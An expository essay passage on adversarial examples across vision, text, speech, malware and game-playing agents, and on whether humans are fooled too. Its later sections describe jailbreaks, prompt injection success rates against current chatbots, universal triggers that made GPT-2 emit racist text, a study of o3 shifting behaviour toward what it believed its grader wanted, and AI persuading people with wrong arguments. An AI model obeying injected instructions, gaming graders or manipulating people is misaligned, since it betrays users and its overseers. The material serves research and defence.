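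### Shape bias in later models

The shortcut paper also connects adversarial examples with visible shortcuts such as texture. We can test that connection by checking what happened to adversarial examples as classifiers relied less on texture. Later networks came much closer to people's responses on Geirhos and colleagues' original pictures.

| Model | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 22% |
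| ResNet-50, varied alterations to training pictures | 62% |
| ResNet-50, pictures redrawn as paintings | 81% |
| ViT-22B | 87% |
| Parti, an image generator | 92% |
| Stable Diffusion, an image generator | 93% |
| People | 96% |
| Imagen, an image generator | 99% |

The 62% comes from Hermann and colleagues, who used only augmentation, the common practice of randomly altering training pictures. The standard method crops each picture at random, sometimes to as little as 8% of its area, which can remove the object's outline. Hermann and colleagues kept at least 64%, added colour changes, blur and noise, and trained for longer. ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. They also found that networks could be trained to classify pictures by shape at least as easily as by texture, and concluded that the bias came mainly from the data.

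The 87% was a record when *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reported it. The model, ViT-22B, is a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and relates every patch to every other, and it had trained on about 4 billion images. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) obtained the three higher machine scores by using image generators as classifiers, even though all three were smaller than ViT-22B and had trained on less data. The best of them exceeded the human average, though individual people range from 92% to 99%.

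Progress has not removed texture bias from all models. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found that, in models that answer questions about pictures, shape bias was not consistently related to the size of the language model. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), standard vision networks still mostly followed texture on a new set of pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, while networks trained with guidance from language relied much more on shape. A high score does not guarantee human-like vision either. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) found that the best models matched or exceeded people's accuracy on distorted pictures, but their answers to individual pictures still differed from people's.

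### The 2025 challenge to the original finding

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the original test was unfair. The "texture" in the combined pictures often included colour and pieces of outline. It covered the background as well as the object, which gave networks more evidence for the texture than for the shape. People answered by clicking on icons showing object silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

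Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time instead of making two kinds conflict. They cut pictures into nine squares and shuffled the squares to disrupt overall shape, or used 36 squares to disrupt local shape as well. They smoothed away fine detail to reduce texture, and turned pictures grey to remove colour. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals. CLIP is a model trained to match pictures with captions.

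| Viewer | Nine pieces | 36 pieces | Less texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Cutting pictures into 36 pieces hurt the basic ResNet-50 more than any other change. This left the texture within each piece intact, so texture alone was not enough for the network. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel, and that better training reduces this dependence.

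The comparison between shape and texture is less secure because the alterations were not equally strong. By the researchers' own measures, smoothing at almost the same setting left about 52% of the texture, while cutting a picture into 36 pieces left only about 18% of the shape. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their alterations reduced features without eliminating them, and that shuffling may confuse networks by creating artificial edges. The basic network still differed greatly from people, so the study challenges the label "texture bias" more than the claim that such networks process images differently from people. Satellite-image classifiers relied on texture more than classifiers of everyday photographs did, which suggests that reliance on texture also depends on the task.

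*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports further problems. The formula for shape bias gives the same score to a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures as to one that recognises 80% and 20%. People also often could not recognise the textures. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their answers scored 0.73 for the shapes but only 0.29 for the textures.

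Kim and colleagues made a new set of pictures with clearer shapes and textures, and scored networks by how highly they ranked the correct label instead of by their share of correct answers. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49, almost exactly neutral, compared with 0.77 on the old pictures. But the new pictures present shape and texture separately, so they measure how well a network recognises each alone. A network could recognise both equally well and still follow texture when the two disagree.

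### Whether shape bias brought adversarial robustness

Geirhos and colleagues hoped that relying on shape would make networks more robust, since noise, rain and snow disturb textures more than outlines. The ResNet-50 trained only on redrawn pictures coped better than the ordinary network with most of the distortions in their main test, though not with blur. On a separate benchmark of 15 kinds of corruption, its average error score was 77.3, slightly worse than the ordinary network's 76.7. A network trained on both redrawn and original pictures did best, with 69.3. None of these tests included an adversarial attack.

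Later work studied shape bias separately from the training that produced it. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) found that training first on pictures reduced to their edges raised shape bias but did not consistently improve robustness to corruption. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) found that networks with more shape bias usually handled changes in style better but noise worse. The benefits of the redrawn pictures may therefore have come from their variety.

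Some evidence linked shape bias to adversarial robustness. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) reported that adversarial training made networks more shape-biased and better at recognising silhouettes. This does not establish that relying on shape makes a network resist attacks. Attacks within the usual size limits change an image far less than giving a cat an elephant's skin does, and a network that relies on outlines might still respond to faint patterns along them.

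In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) tested the relationship more broadly by comparing 48 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in training, including some trained adversarially and some trained on redrawn pictures. Shape bias did not reliably predict a network's performance across ordinary pictures, corrupted pictures, drawings and adversarial attacks. Networks with more shape bias were less accurate on ordinary pictures, so training for accuracy alone does little to favour shape in this architecture.

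Kim and colleagues' results also weaken the evidence that making a network harder to fool shifts its preference from texture to shape. On the old pictures, adversarial training seemed to raise the preference for shape more than methods designed to do so. On their clearer pictures, the 12 adversarially trained networks showed no significant change. If the new test is better, a network can become much harder to fool without switching from texture to shape. Texture bias and adversarial vulnerability may both be shortcuts in the 2020 paper's sense, but reducing one has not reliably reduced the other.

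## Experiments on whether people are fooled too

For several years researchers mostly assumed, without testing it, that adversarial examples do not fool people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) argued in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that if the brain resists such pictures, it must have some mechanism that engineers could copy. If it doesn't, they suggested, engineers might do better to design systems that stay secure even though parts of them can be fooled.

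If people are not fooled, that would support the narrow reading that only machine vision is fragile, since it would show that good vision can be robust. If people are fooled too, the weakness would be less clearly a machine defect. That result would also weaken the standard for judging machines, because the "correct" label for a picture is usually whatever people say it is.

Researchers cannot calculate the gradient of a brain, so they rely on transfer, making pictures that fool networks and testing whether those pictures also affect people.

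### Pictures shown for a fraction of a second

Elsayed and colleagues attacked ten networks at once, because a picture that fools many networks is more likely to fool another. They also imitated how the eye blurs anything away from the centre of gaze. They changed each pixel value by up to 32 of the 255 brightness steps. People could see the changes, but an unhurried person would normally still call the picture the same thing.

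The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashing patterns that interrupted further processing. They then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". As a control, the researchers added the perturbation upside down, which kept the amount of noise the same but meant the perturbation no longer matched the picture.

People made more mistakes on the adversarial pictures than on the controls. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) later reanalysed the same experiment and put the difference at four to nine percentage points. Accuracy fell far more, by 72 to 89 points, for two networks that were not used to design the pictures.

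Extra mistakes could mean that the noise hid important details. Elsayed and colleagues therefore showed people pictures for which both labels were wrong, such as an aeroplane altered so that a network would label it a dog, and made them choose "cat" or "dog". People chose the label the attack targeted more than half the time. Noise that only hid details would not have favoured that label.

Elsayed and colleagues reported that people were generally not fooled when they could look for as long as they liked, and suggested two explanations. The brain's feedback connections, which the networks lacked, might make people more robust once they have time to work. Or people might still be vulnerable to other pictures that an attack on networks without feedback would not find. Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog test with 50 new people and no time limit. They still made more errors on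 adversarial pictures (13.5%) than on controls (8.9%), so some of the original effect may have come from noise covering useful parts of the animal.

### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, gave people unlimited time but a different task. They told participants that a machine had named each picture, sometimes giving it a surprising name, and asked them to guess the name. They ran eight experiments with 1,800 people in total. The first used 48 abstract patterns that a network had confidently labelled as familiar objects, such as a golden blob labelled "bagel". When offered the network's label and a random one, people chose the network's 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

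In another experiment, people chose from all 48 labels. Zhou and Firestone reported that 88% of them agreed with the network more often than chance would predict. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, showed that this measure required very little agreement. Guessing gives one match in 48 on average, so anyone with two matches counted as agreeing, as did half of those with exactly one. Random guessing would therefore have produced 45% agreement. People matched the network on about 10% of the pictures, against about 2% for guessing, and no participant matched it on as many as half.

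Agreement between people and the network was also weak for other kinds of pictures. It was 16% for altered handwritten digits, compared with 11% for guessing. For computer-rendered objects from the team that made the printed turtle, people preferred the network's label to a random one about 60% of the time.

Dujmović and colleagues then took ten of the abstract patterns and offered people wrong labels that also suited the picture. One pattern contained a glowing orange curve, which the network classified as a volcano, so the other choices were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Agreement with the network fell from 49.8% with randomly chosen wrong labels to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The network's confidence in its label was more than 99%, even with all the competing labels available. People seem to have ruled out implausible answers by colour and outline, without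 recognising the object named by the network's label.

Zhou and Firestone themselves distinguished looking like something from looking to *be* that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone mistaking it for one, but a classifier has to output a label, which cannot show the difference. They also doubted that people could find a gibbon in the altered panda. They thought the limits of eyesight and computer screens might explain this, rather than how people recognise objects, since some perturbations are too small to change any pixel on the screen.

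### Subtle changes and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues tested smaller changes, of 2 to 16 brightness steps, and gave participants no time limit. Each of their three main experiments had about 390 participants, who saw two nearly identical versions of a picture side by side. In the most informative experiment, the researchers altered one version towards one class and the other towards a second class, neither of which was in the picture. In some blocks of trials they asked about the first class, for example which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat. In other blocks they asked about the second class. People's choices shifted with the question, so they were not just picking the clearer picture.

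Even a change of two steps measurably affected people's choices. In 52% of trials, people chose the version that the attack predicted, compared with 50% for guessing. A network not used to make the pictures did so in 85.3% of trials. If the perturbation decided the answer on some trials and the viewer picked at random on the rest, the perturbation would have decided about 4% of people's answers and 71% of the network's.

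The effect on people grew with the size of the change, but even at 16 steps they made relatively few errors when classifying a single altered picture. The perturbation influenced their choices when the question had no right answer. With hundreds of participants, a bias of two points can be statistically reliable but far too weak to make someone mistake an omelette for a cat.

A further experiment with 396 people compared pictures altered to fool convolutional networks with pictures altered to fool vision transformers. People more often picked the pictures made to fool transformers as the better examples of the false class. The perturbations in those pictures followed the edges in the originals more closely, and the transformers relied slightly more on shape than the convolutional networks did. However, how closely the perturbations followed edges correlated only weakly (0.16) with people's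 choices on individual pairs.

### Attacks on robust networks

The largest effect on people came from attacking networks that are hard to fool. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, altered animal pictures using either an ordinary network or adversarially trained versions of it. In their experiment, 119 people saw the altered pictures for 200 milliseconds each and chose among nine animal categories.

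The researchers limited the changes to a Euclidean distance of 30, or about 20 brightness steps per pixel value if spread evenly. Two typical photographs are about 130 apart, and random noise of size 30 does not affect what people see. Changes designed with the ordinary network also had almost no effect on people. But when they used a network trained against attacks of size 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original animal.

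The attacks could also steer people towards a chosen category. At the same limit, people named the intended animal about 60% of the time, while guessing would give 11%. Blending in part of a real photograph of that animal, within that limit, had no noticeable effect. The disruption changed little as viewing time varied from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds, so brief viewing does not explain it.

Some of the robust networks therefore responded to these changes much more like people do, but people typically needed a change about twice as large to be disrupted as much. This partial match was the main evidence in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*.

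The table compares people and networks shown the same kind of altered picture, with most changes given in brightness steps.

| Experiment | Size of change | Effect on people | Effect on networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues, brief viewing | Up to 32 steps | 4 to 9 points more errors than on controls | 72 to 89 points more errors than on controls |
| Zhou and Firestone, 48 labels | Whole pattern is artificial | 10% chose the network's label (guessing: 2%) | Gave that label with high confidence |
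| Veerabadran and colleagues, unlimited viewing | Up to 2 steps | 52% followed the attack (guessing: 50%) | 85.3% followed the attack |
| Gaziv and colleagues, attack on a robust network | About 20 steps on average | About 90% of answers disrupted | Same disruption from a change about half as large |

The last row measures something different from the others. In the first experiment, a person with plenty of time would still have given the original label, so the researchers could say they had fooled people. In Gaziv and colleagues' pictures, the attack often drew recognisable features of another animal. If a person with plenty of time would also see that animal, the network's new answer is correct, and the attack has edited the picture efficiently rather than produced an adversarial example.

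At a distance of 30, many of these pictures no longer keep their original label, although adversarial training assumes they do. A network trained to keep answering "dog" would resist the attack by giving a different answer than people do.

### Evidence for both readings

The features shared by people and models support the general reading. An attack designed without any model of the brain can still shift people's judgements slightly towards the target class, which suggests that some perturbations contain real information about that class, as Ilyas and colleagues argued. This result also makes it less likely that all such patterns are artefacts in Buckner's sense, since the human visual system responds to some of them despite being very different.

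One argument for the narrow reading is the size of the gap between networks and people. Changes that fool ordinary networks almost every time have almost no effect on people, and adversarial training has already removed much of the difference on one test. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that the rest may exist because people learn from richer experience, use vision for many purposes, perceive objects in three dimensions and have extensive feedback connections in the brain. Engineers could work on these differences, and some networks with comparable properties have been more robust.

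Neither side knows how robust people are. These experiments tested people only with pictures made to fool models, and the rules that researchers adopted after 2018 would not accept such a test as enough for a model's defence. For this reason, Gaziv and colleagues call their figures lower bounds. Researchers with a better model of the brain might find smaller changes that fool people, but the experiments so far give no evidence that invisible changes make people fail on nearly every picture.

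### From vision to values

Some writers on AI alignment have extended the comparison from what people see to what they value. The Alignment Forum's *Human-AI Safety* page lists several posts on this by Wei Dai, including *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, from around 2018. Dai argues that human brains, like trained networks, developed without anyone designing them to be safe, so human values may make sense only in a small range of situations. A powerful AI system could take people outside that range even if its goals were benign, for example by offering them unfamiliar choices faster than they could think them through. It could also find arguments that are extremely persuasive but wrong, so a system that did whatever people approved of would not necessarily be safe.

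Another forum writer cited recordings showing that monkeys' visual neurons were about as sensitive to adversarial changes as units in adversarially trained networks. The writer reasoned that the cortex has a similar structure throughout, so a person's concept of "good" is probably about as robust as their concept of "dog".

This is an extrapolation from vision. None of the four experiments tested moral judgment, and choosing a label after a fifth of a second is very different from deciding how to live. In the forum discussion, a critic replied that people can reason explicitly and notice when a situation is strange. Elsayed and colleagues' finding that people did better with more time is loosely similar. Dai answered that intuition and reasoning can fail together, as when someone wants a conclusion to be true. He gave cults and conspiracy theories as possible examples of people exploiting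 this.

A more basic objection is that values have no outside ground truth to check them against. An altered photograph of a cat began as a photograph of a cat, whatever anyone says about it later. If someone sincerely approves of a strange future, it is unclear what would make the approval a mistake. The objector granted that values can be inconsistent or change over time, but considered those different problems. A person might also be indifferent between two completely alien situations, and that would not be a malfunction.

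Dai had no definitive answer, but suggested that a value someone can defend after careful thought seems less arbitrary than one caused by a cosmic ray striking the brain. People can also be wrong about the facts their values depend on, as when a charity appeals strongly to donors but helps nobody. These replies explain how a quick judgment can be mistaken, because the person's own considered judgment can correct it. They help less if the optimised input has changed the considered judgment too. Elsayed and colleagues foresaw a similar difficulty in vision, where anyone trying to fool people who have unlimited time will need a better standard of truth than human labels.

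## Adversarial text, from reading comprehension tests to chatbots

If adversarial examples came from a defect in machine vision, models that read text should not have them. An attacker can change thousands of pixel values in a picture by amounts too small to see, and text has no equivalent. Other researchers had begun attacking text models several years before contractors fooled Redwood Research's injury filter, which read stories.

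### When the change cannot be invisible

Any change to a word is visible, and changing even one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. The closest equivalent to invisible noise in an image would be a paraphrase, but Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, judged that programs could not yet paraphrase reliably. They instead allowed noticeable changes, as long as a person would still give the same answer.

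Jia and Liang call an image classifier under attack overly sensitive, because it treats two pictures as different when they look the same to a person. They also looked for the opposite mistake in text models, which may be overly stable and treat two sentences as equivalent when they mean different things, such as "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881". Adversarial training on pictures teaches a model to ignore small changes, which could make an overly stable model worse.

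### A misleading sentence about a quarterback

Jia and Liang used SQuAD, a collection of 107,785 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. The answer to each question is a word or phrase in the paragraph. Researchers score answers by F1, which combines precision *P*, the share of the model's words that belong to the correct answer, with recall *R*, the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave:

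$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

If the correct answer is "John Elway" and the model outputs "Elway", precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.67, or 67 on the usual 0 to 100 scale. The best system of the time averaged 84.7, not far below the human score of 91.2.

The attack added one sentence to the end of each paragraph, in four steps:

1. Change the question so that it asks about something else, for instance by swapping names and numbers for similar ones.
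2. Pick a false answer of the right type, such as a person's name.
3. Combine the changed question and the false answer into a statement.
4. Have crowdworkers correct the grammar and discard any statement that contradicts the true answer.

One question asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. The answer in the accompanying paragraph was John Elway, and a leading model answered correctly. After Jia and Liang added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the paragraph, the model answered "Jeff Dean".

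In the main test, the attack tried up to five versions of the sentence and kept the one that produced the worst answer. A milder test used one version chosen at random. The table gives average F1 scores.

| Reader | Original paragraph | One random sentence | Worst of up to five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen published models | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

The random sentence gives the fairer comparison because people make occasional mistakes whatever they read, so picking the worst of five attempts lowers their score even if the added sentences have no effect. When people got a question wrong only after the attack, they took their answer from the added sentence 27.3% of the time, compared with 96.6% for the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely.

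The models seem to have picked the passage that shared the most words with the question and answered with a phrase of the right type from it. The best model was more likely to stay correct under attack when the question repeated a run of words from the original paragraph. All sixteen models did much worse under attack, including a simple logistic regression whose score fell from 50.4 to 23.2, so the weakness was not limited to deep networks.

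A less restrained attack searched for any ten words, grammatical or not, that would mislead the model. It cut the average score of four models from 75.7 to 6.7. When the search was limited to common English words and could not borrow any from the question, the average still fell to 46.1. The ten words were usually gibberish, and Jia and Liang found that they contradicted the true answer in none of 100 cases.

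Retraining one model on paragraphs with added sentences raised its score under the main attack from 34.8 to 70.4. When Jia and Liang moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different false answers, the retrained model scored only 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject names like Jeff Dean as answers. Later researchers made more varied distractors partly to prevent this, according to *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019).

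### Judging by word overlap

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor", but not from "The actor was paid by the judge". A model could get the first pair right without understanding either sentence, by assuming that a sentence follows whenever all its words appear in the other.

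In a standard training set of 392,702 pairs, McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 that supported that rule and 261 that contradicted it, so it was right in about 89% of the cases where it applied. A model could also get about half the exceptions right with another crude rule, since 133 of them had a word like "not" in the first sentence only.

McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 new pairs from templates and tested four models on them, including BERT, one of the best language models of the time. The overlap rule, or a narrower version of it, gave the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest. All four models were almost always correct when the rule was correct. When the rule was wrong, most of their scores were below 10%, although guessing would have given 50%.

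BERT scored 0% on pairs such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". Other research had found that BERT could tell subjects from objects in a grammar test, so it probably had the information it needed. Its training on sentence pairs had rarely required that information.

Crowdworkers found the new pairs hard too, but for other reasons. Their accuracy averaged 76%, and was about the same when the rule failed (77%) as when it worked (75%). Three linguists averaged 97%.

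McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 similar pairs to the training data, an increase of about 8%. All but one of the retrained models did very well on new examples of the same types. The other model ignored word order, so it could not distinguish some of the pairs. The improvement also carried over to a separate set of sentences about comparisons. But when the researchers left some types of pair out of the added data, BERT got every example of one of those types wrong. It had probably learned that nothing follows from a passive sentence, because every passive sentence in the added data was labeled that way.

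### Short phrases that work on almost any input

Jia and Liang wrote a new distractor for every question. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for a single phrase that would cause the same error across a whole dataset:

$$\min_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[L(\tilde{y},\, f(a; t))\big]$$

Here *a* is the phrase, *t* is a text drawn from the dataset, *f*(*a*; *t*) is the model's answer when it reads both, and *ỹ* is the wrong answer the attacker wants. The search averages over texts, much as the search that produced the printed turtle averaged over viewpoints.

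Some of the phrases were single words. Three models that judged whether one sentence follows from another were about 90% accurate on pairs where it does. Putting "nobody" at the start of the second sentence cut their accuracy to 0.5% or less, even for a model that the researchers had not used in the search. "Nobody" might make a person hesitate too, because it can reverse a sentence's meaning, but "championship" doesn't do that and still cut accuracy to below 1% in all three models.

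Wallace and colleagues traced these words to the training data. They ranked words by pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often a word and a label occur together than they would by chance:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w, c) = \log \frac{p(w, c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

If a third of all pairs were contradictions, but 90% of the pairs containing a certain word were, that word's PMI with the contradiction label would be log(0.9 / 0.333), or about 1. "Nobody" ranked highest for contradictions. The researchers then took other words from the top of the ranking, without any search. Adding "tv" reduced one model's accuracy to 1.45%.

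The attack hardly worked in the opposite direction. No added word could make the models judge that many contradictory sentences followed from the first, and accuracy on contradictions fell by only 8 to 19 points on average. Wallace and colleagues suspected that the models relied on word overlap, the rule that McCoy and colleagues had identified. A fixed word cannot increase the overlap for every pair of sentences.

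Other phrases had no such explanation. Adding "zoning tapping fiennes" to positive film reviews cut a model's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. A nonsensical string made GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, produce explicitly racist text in 63 of 100 samples. The string contained the name of a racial group, but that word alone produced such text in only 2% of samples. The same string also worked on a version of GPT-2 about three times as large.

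### Which errors come from unintended features

An error is good evidence of an unintended feature if researchers can name the rule the model is using, find support for it in the training data, and predict new failures from it. McCoy and colleagues' experiment meets this standard best, because they worked out the rule beforehand and never searched for inputs that fooled a particular model. Word overlap is a shortcut in the sense the Tübingen group used for texture and background. The words "nobody" and "tv" also meet the standard, because the ranking predicted which words would work.

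Jia and Liang's grammatical sentences probably belong with them, although the evidence for the rule comes mainly from the pattern of errors. Wallace and colleagues later supported part of Jia and Liang's explanation. They designed phrases to make a reading comprehension model give a false answer to "who", "when" or "where" questions, and the phrases succeeded nearly half the time. When they cut each question down to its first word, the phrases succeeded every time. The model was largely picking whatever looked like a name, a date or a place.

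The gibberish, the words added to film reviews and the string that affected GPT-2 show only fragility so far. They show that a search can find inputs that cause errors, but not what the models were responding to. These errors may not be random, since the experiment with mislabelled pictures showed that patterns that look like noise to people can still predict the label. Nobody would have guessed "championship" without a search either, but it reflected a regularity in the data.

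### Speech and malware

Attacks on speech recognisers and malware detectors make it harder to blame the results on some peculiarity of language. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tried to alter each of 100 recordings so that a speech recogniser would transcribe it as each of ten randomly chosen phrases, and they succeeded every time. The added noise was quieter than the speech by about 31 decibels on average, roughly the difference between a person talking and the background noise in a quiet room. They knew the model's parameters and fed it the files directly, without playing them through a loudspeaker. Malware is a more demanding test, because sound is a continuous signal like a picture. In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) attacked networks that check Android apps for a long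 list of features, each either present or absent. The altered apps still had to work, so they only added harmless entries to a file that describes the app. The networks then classified up to 85% of the malicious apps as safe.

### Misleading current models about a task

The models in these experiments were tiny compared with today's, and most did a single job. A crafted input can make a chatbot fail in at least two ways. The chatbot may get a fact or a calculation wrong while carrying out the user's request, or it may do something its developers trained it not to do.

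Jia and Liang's attack was the misleading kind, and similar attacks still affect much newer models. *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that irrelevant material in a prompt cut the accuracy of step-by-step reasoning models by up to 60%. Some models followed the distraction without mentioning it in their answers. Further training raised a small model's score on one of the harder tests from 4.9% to 57.8%.

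*The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) tested how models respond when a reference passage contains remarks that look like instructions, but the user only wants the model to work with the passage. Larger models were more likely to act on the remarks. Better reading comprehension can apparently make a model more prone to this mistake. Here too, additional training made the models more robust without reducing their general ability to follow instructions.

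### Getting current models to act against their training

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants such instructions in a web page or an email that an AI system will read. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to help with something it was trained to refuse. Developers and governments now test for both.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before and after release. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, AISI reported that its testers had found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system they examined. But Computer Weekly reported that the time testers needed to find one had risen from minutes to several hours over several generations of models.

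Newer models differ widely in how well they resist jailbreaks. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. Two models withstood every jailbreak FAR.AI tried, and it found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. The other two failed, and the estimated costs differed more than a hundredfold.

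The laboratories' own figures also show progress but not complete success. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra failed to refuse about one request in twelve, though OpenAI also runs separate safety classifiers that may stop some of these. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also describes Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection.

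TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that OpenAI's test attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time when they came from the user and 3.77% of the time when the instructions were in material the model received through a tool. A model can refuse a suspicious user, but it has to read the web page or file to do its job. These rates don't measure the chance of a breach in ordinary use.

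Results also depend on the setting and on how many times an attacker can try. VentureBeat compared Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6 in two settings. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, an attack worked 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% within 200. With the safeguards, the success rate within 200 attempts was 57.1%.

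If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once 86% of the time (1 − 0.822¹⁰ ≈ 0.86). The measured rate was still below 86% after 200 attempts, so the model must have consistently resisted some attacks while remaining open to others. Later models did better, and Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an outside prompt injection benchmark.

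A fix for a known attack is easier to demonstrate than general robustness. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Anthropic added a classifier to Claude Fable 5 after a jailbreak led to US export controls. The classifier blocked that technique in over 99% of cases. Jia and Liang's retrained model also did well against the attack it had seen, but a small variation defeated it. Anthropic's classifier may not have the same weakness, but a high score against one technique cannot rule it out. Companies' scores are also hard to compare, for the same reasons that defences for language models are hard to evaluate in general.

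### A defect of learning rather than of vision

People have made classifiers fail on questions, sentence pairs, film reviews, speech and software, and the most advanced chatbots still fail on some crafted inputs. The strictly narrow reading, that only image classifiers have this problem, is therefore wrong.

The narrow reading fits these results much better if it is widened from machine vision to any system that learns patterns from examples. On this reading, all such systems will pick up shortcuts, which better data or training can correct. McCoy and colleagues' retrained models are good evidence for this. But BERT's new mistake about passive sentences and Jia and Liang's failed retraining suggest that the correction may not extend far beyond the examples people think to add.

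None of these failures requires a model to have goals. BERT labelled sentence pairs, and its errors served no goal. A jailbroken chatbot looks more like the systems that worry safety researchers, because it does something its developers tried to prevent, but its refusal training may simply not have covered the request well. The standard for a correct response also differs, since a person can see that John Elway is the right answer, whereas a refusal is right because the developers decided that the model should refuse.

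A jailbreak test changes only the request, so a high success rate cannot show whether the model is pursuing an aim of its own or following whichever instruction influences it most. Evidence about goals has to come from a different kind of experiment, such as the tests on OpenAI's o3, which changed what the model believed its grader wanted and measured whether its behaviour changed accordingly.

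## Game-playing agents beaten by weak opponents

Unlike a text model, a program that learns a game by playing against copies of itself needs no examples written or labelled by people, because the rules determine who won. It also faces an opponent that is trying to beat it in every training game. If adversarial examples came only from faulty labels or from training without an adversary, such programs should be hard to fool. In experiments with simulated robots and the board game Go, opponents that played badly could still beat them reliably.

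### Opponents that win by lying down

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked agents that controlled simulated robots in three kinds of game. In the first, a runner tries to get past a blocker to a finish line. In the second, a kicker takes a penalty against a goalkeeper. The third is sumo wrestling between two humanoids or two four-legged "ants". Each agent observes the positions of its own and its opponent's joints. The agents had trained by self-play for 680 to 1,360 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues froze each one and trained a new opponent against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many, rewarding the opponent only for winning.

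A normal blocker beat the runner in 47% of games, while the new blocker won 86%. The new blocker never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

The researchers then hid the blocker from the runner by fixing the blocker's reported position at a typical starting value. The runner did worse against the normal blocker, which now won 78% of games, but the runner beat the contorted blocker 99% of the time. An ideal reasoner never does worse on average with more information, because it can ignore whatever doesn't help. The runner had apparently learned to react to its opponent's posture in ways that helped against normal opponents but that an attacker could exploit. This is close to what Ilyas and colleagues meant by a non-robust feature, a connection Gleave and colleagues suggested themselves.

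Unfamiliar behaviour alone does not explain the wins. Opponents that lay limp or moved at random won less than 1% of games against the runner and the wrestlers, though they won 30% to 50% of penalty shootouts. The attack also worked less well in sumo, where a player that falls over loses. The new opponent learned to kneel in the middle of the ring, and one humanoid fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games. Against two other humanoids it won only 62% and 45% of games, less than normal opponents did, and it did much worse against the ants. It takes 15 numbers to describe an ant's position and 24 to describe a humanoid's, so the result fits the idea that attacks get easier as the attacker controls more of the input, although a four-legged player is probably also harder to topple.

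### What an opponent can change

In the Pong attack that OpenAI described in 2017, an outsider altered the pixels the program received. An opponent inside the game can only make moves. Gleave and colleagues express this by folding the frozen agent into the rules of the attacker's world:

$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu), \qquad a_\nu \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s)$$

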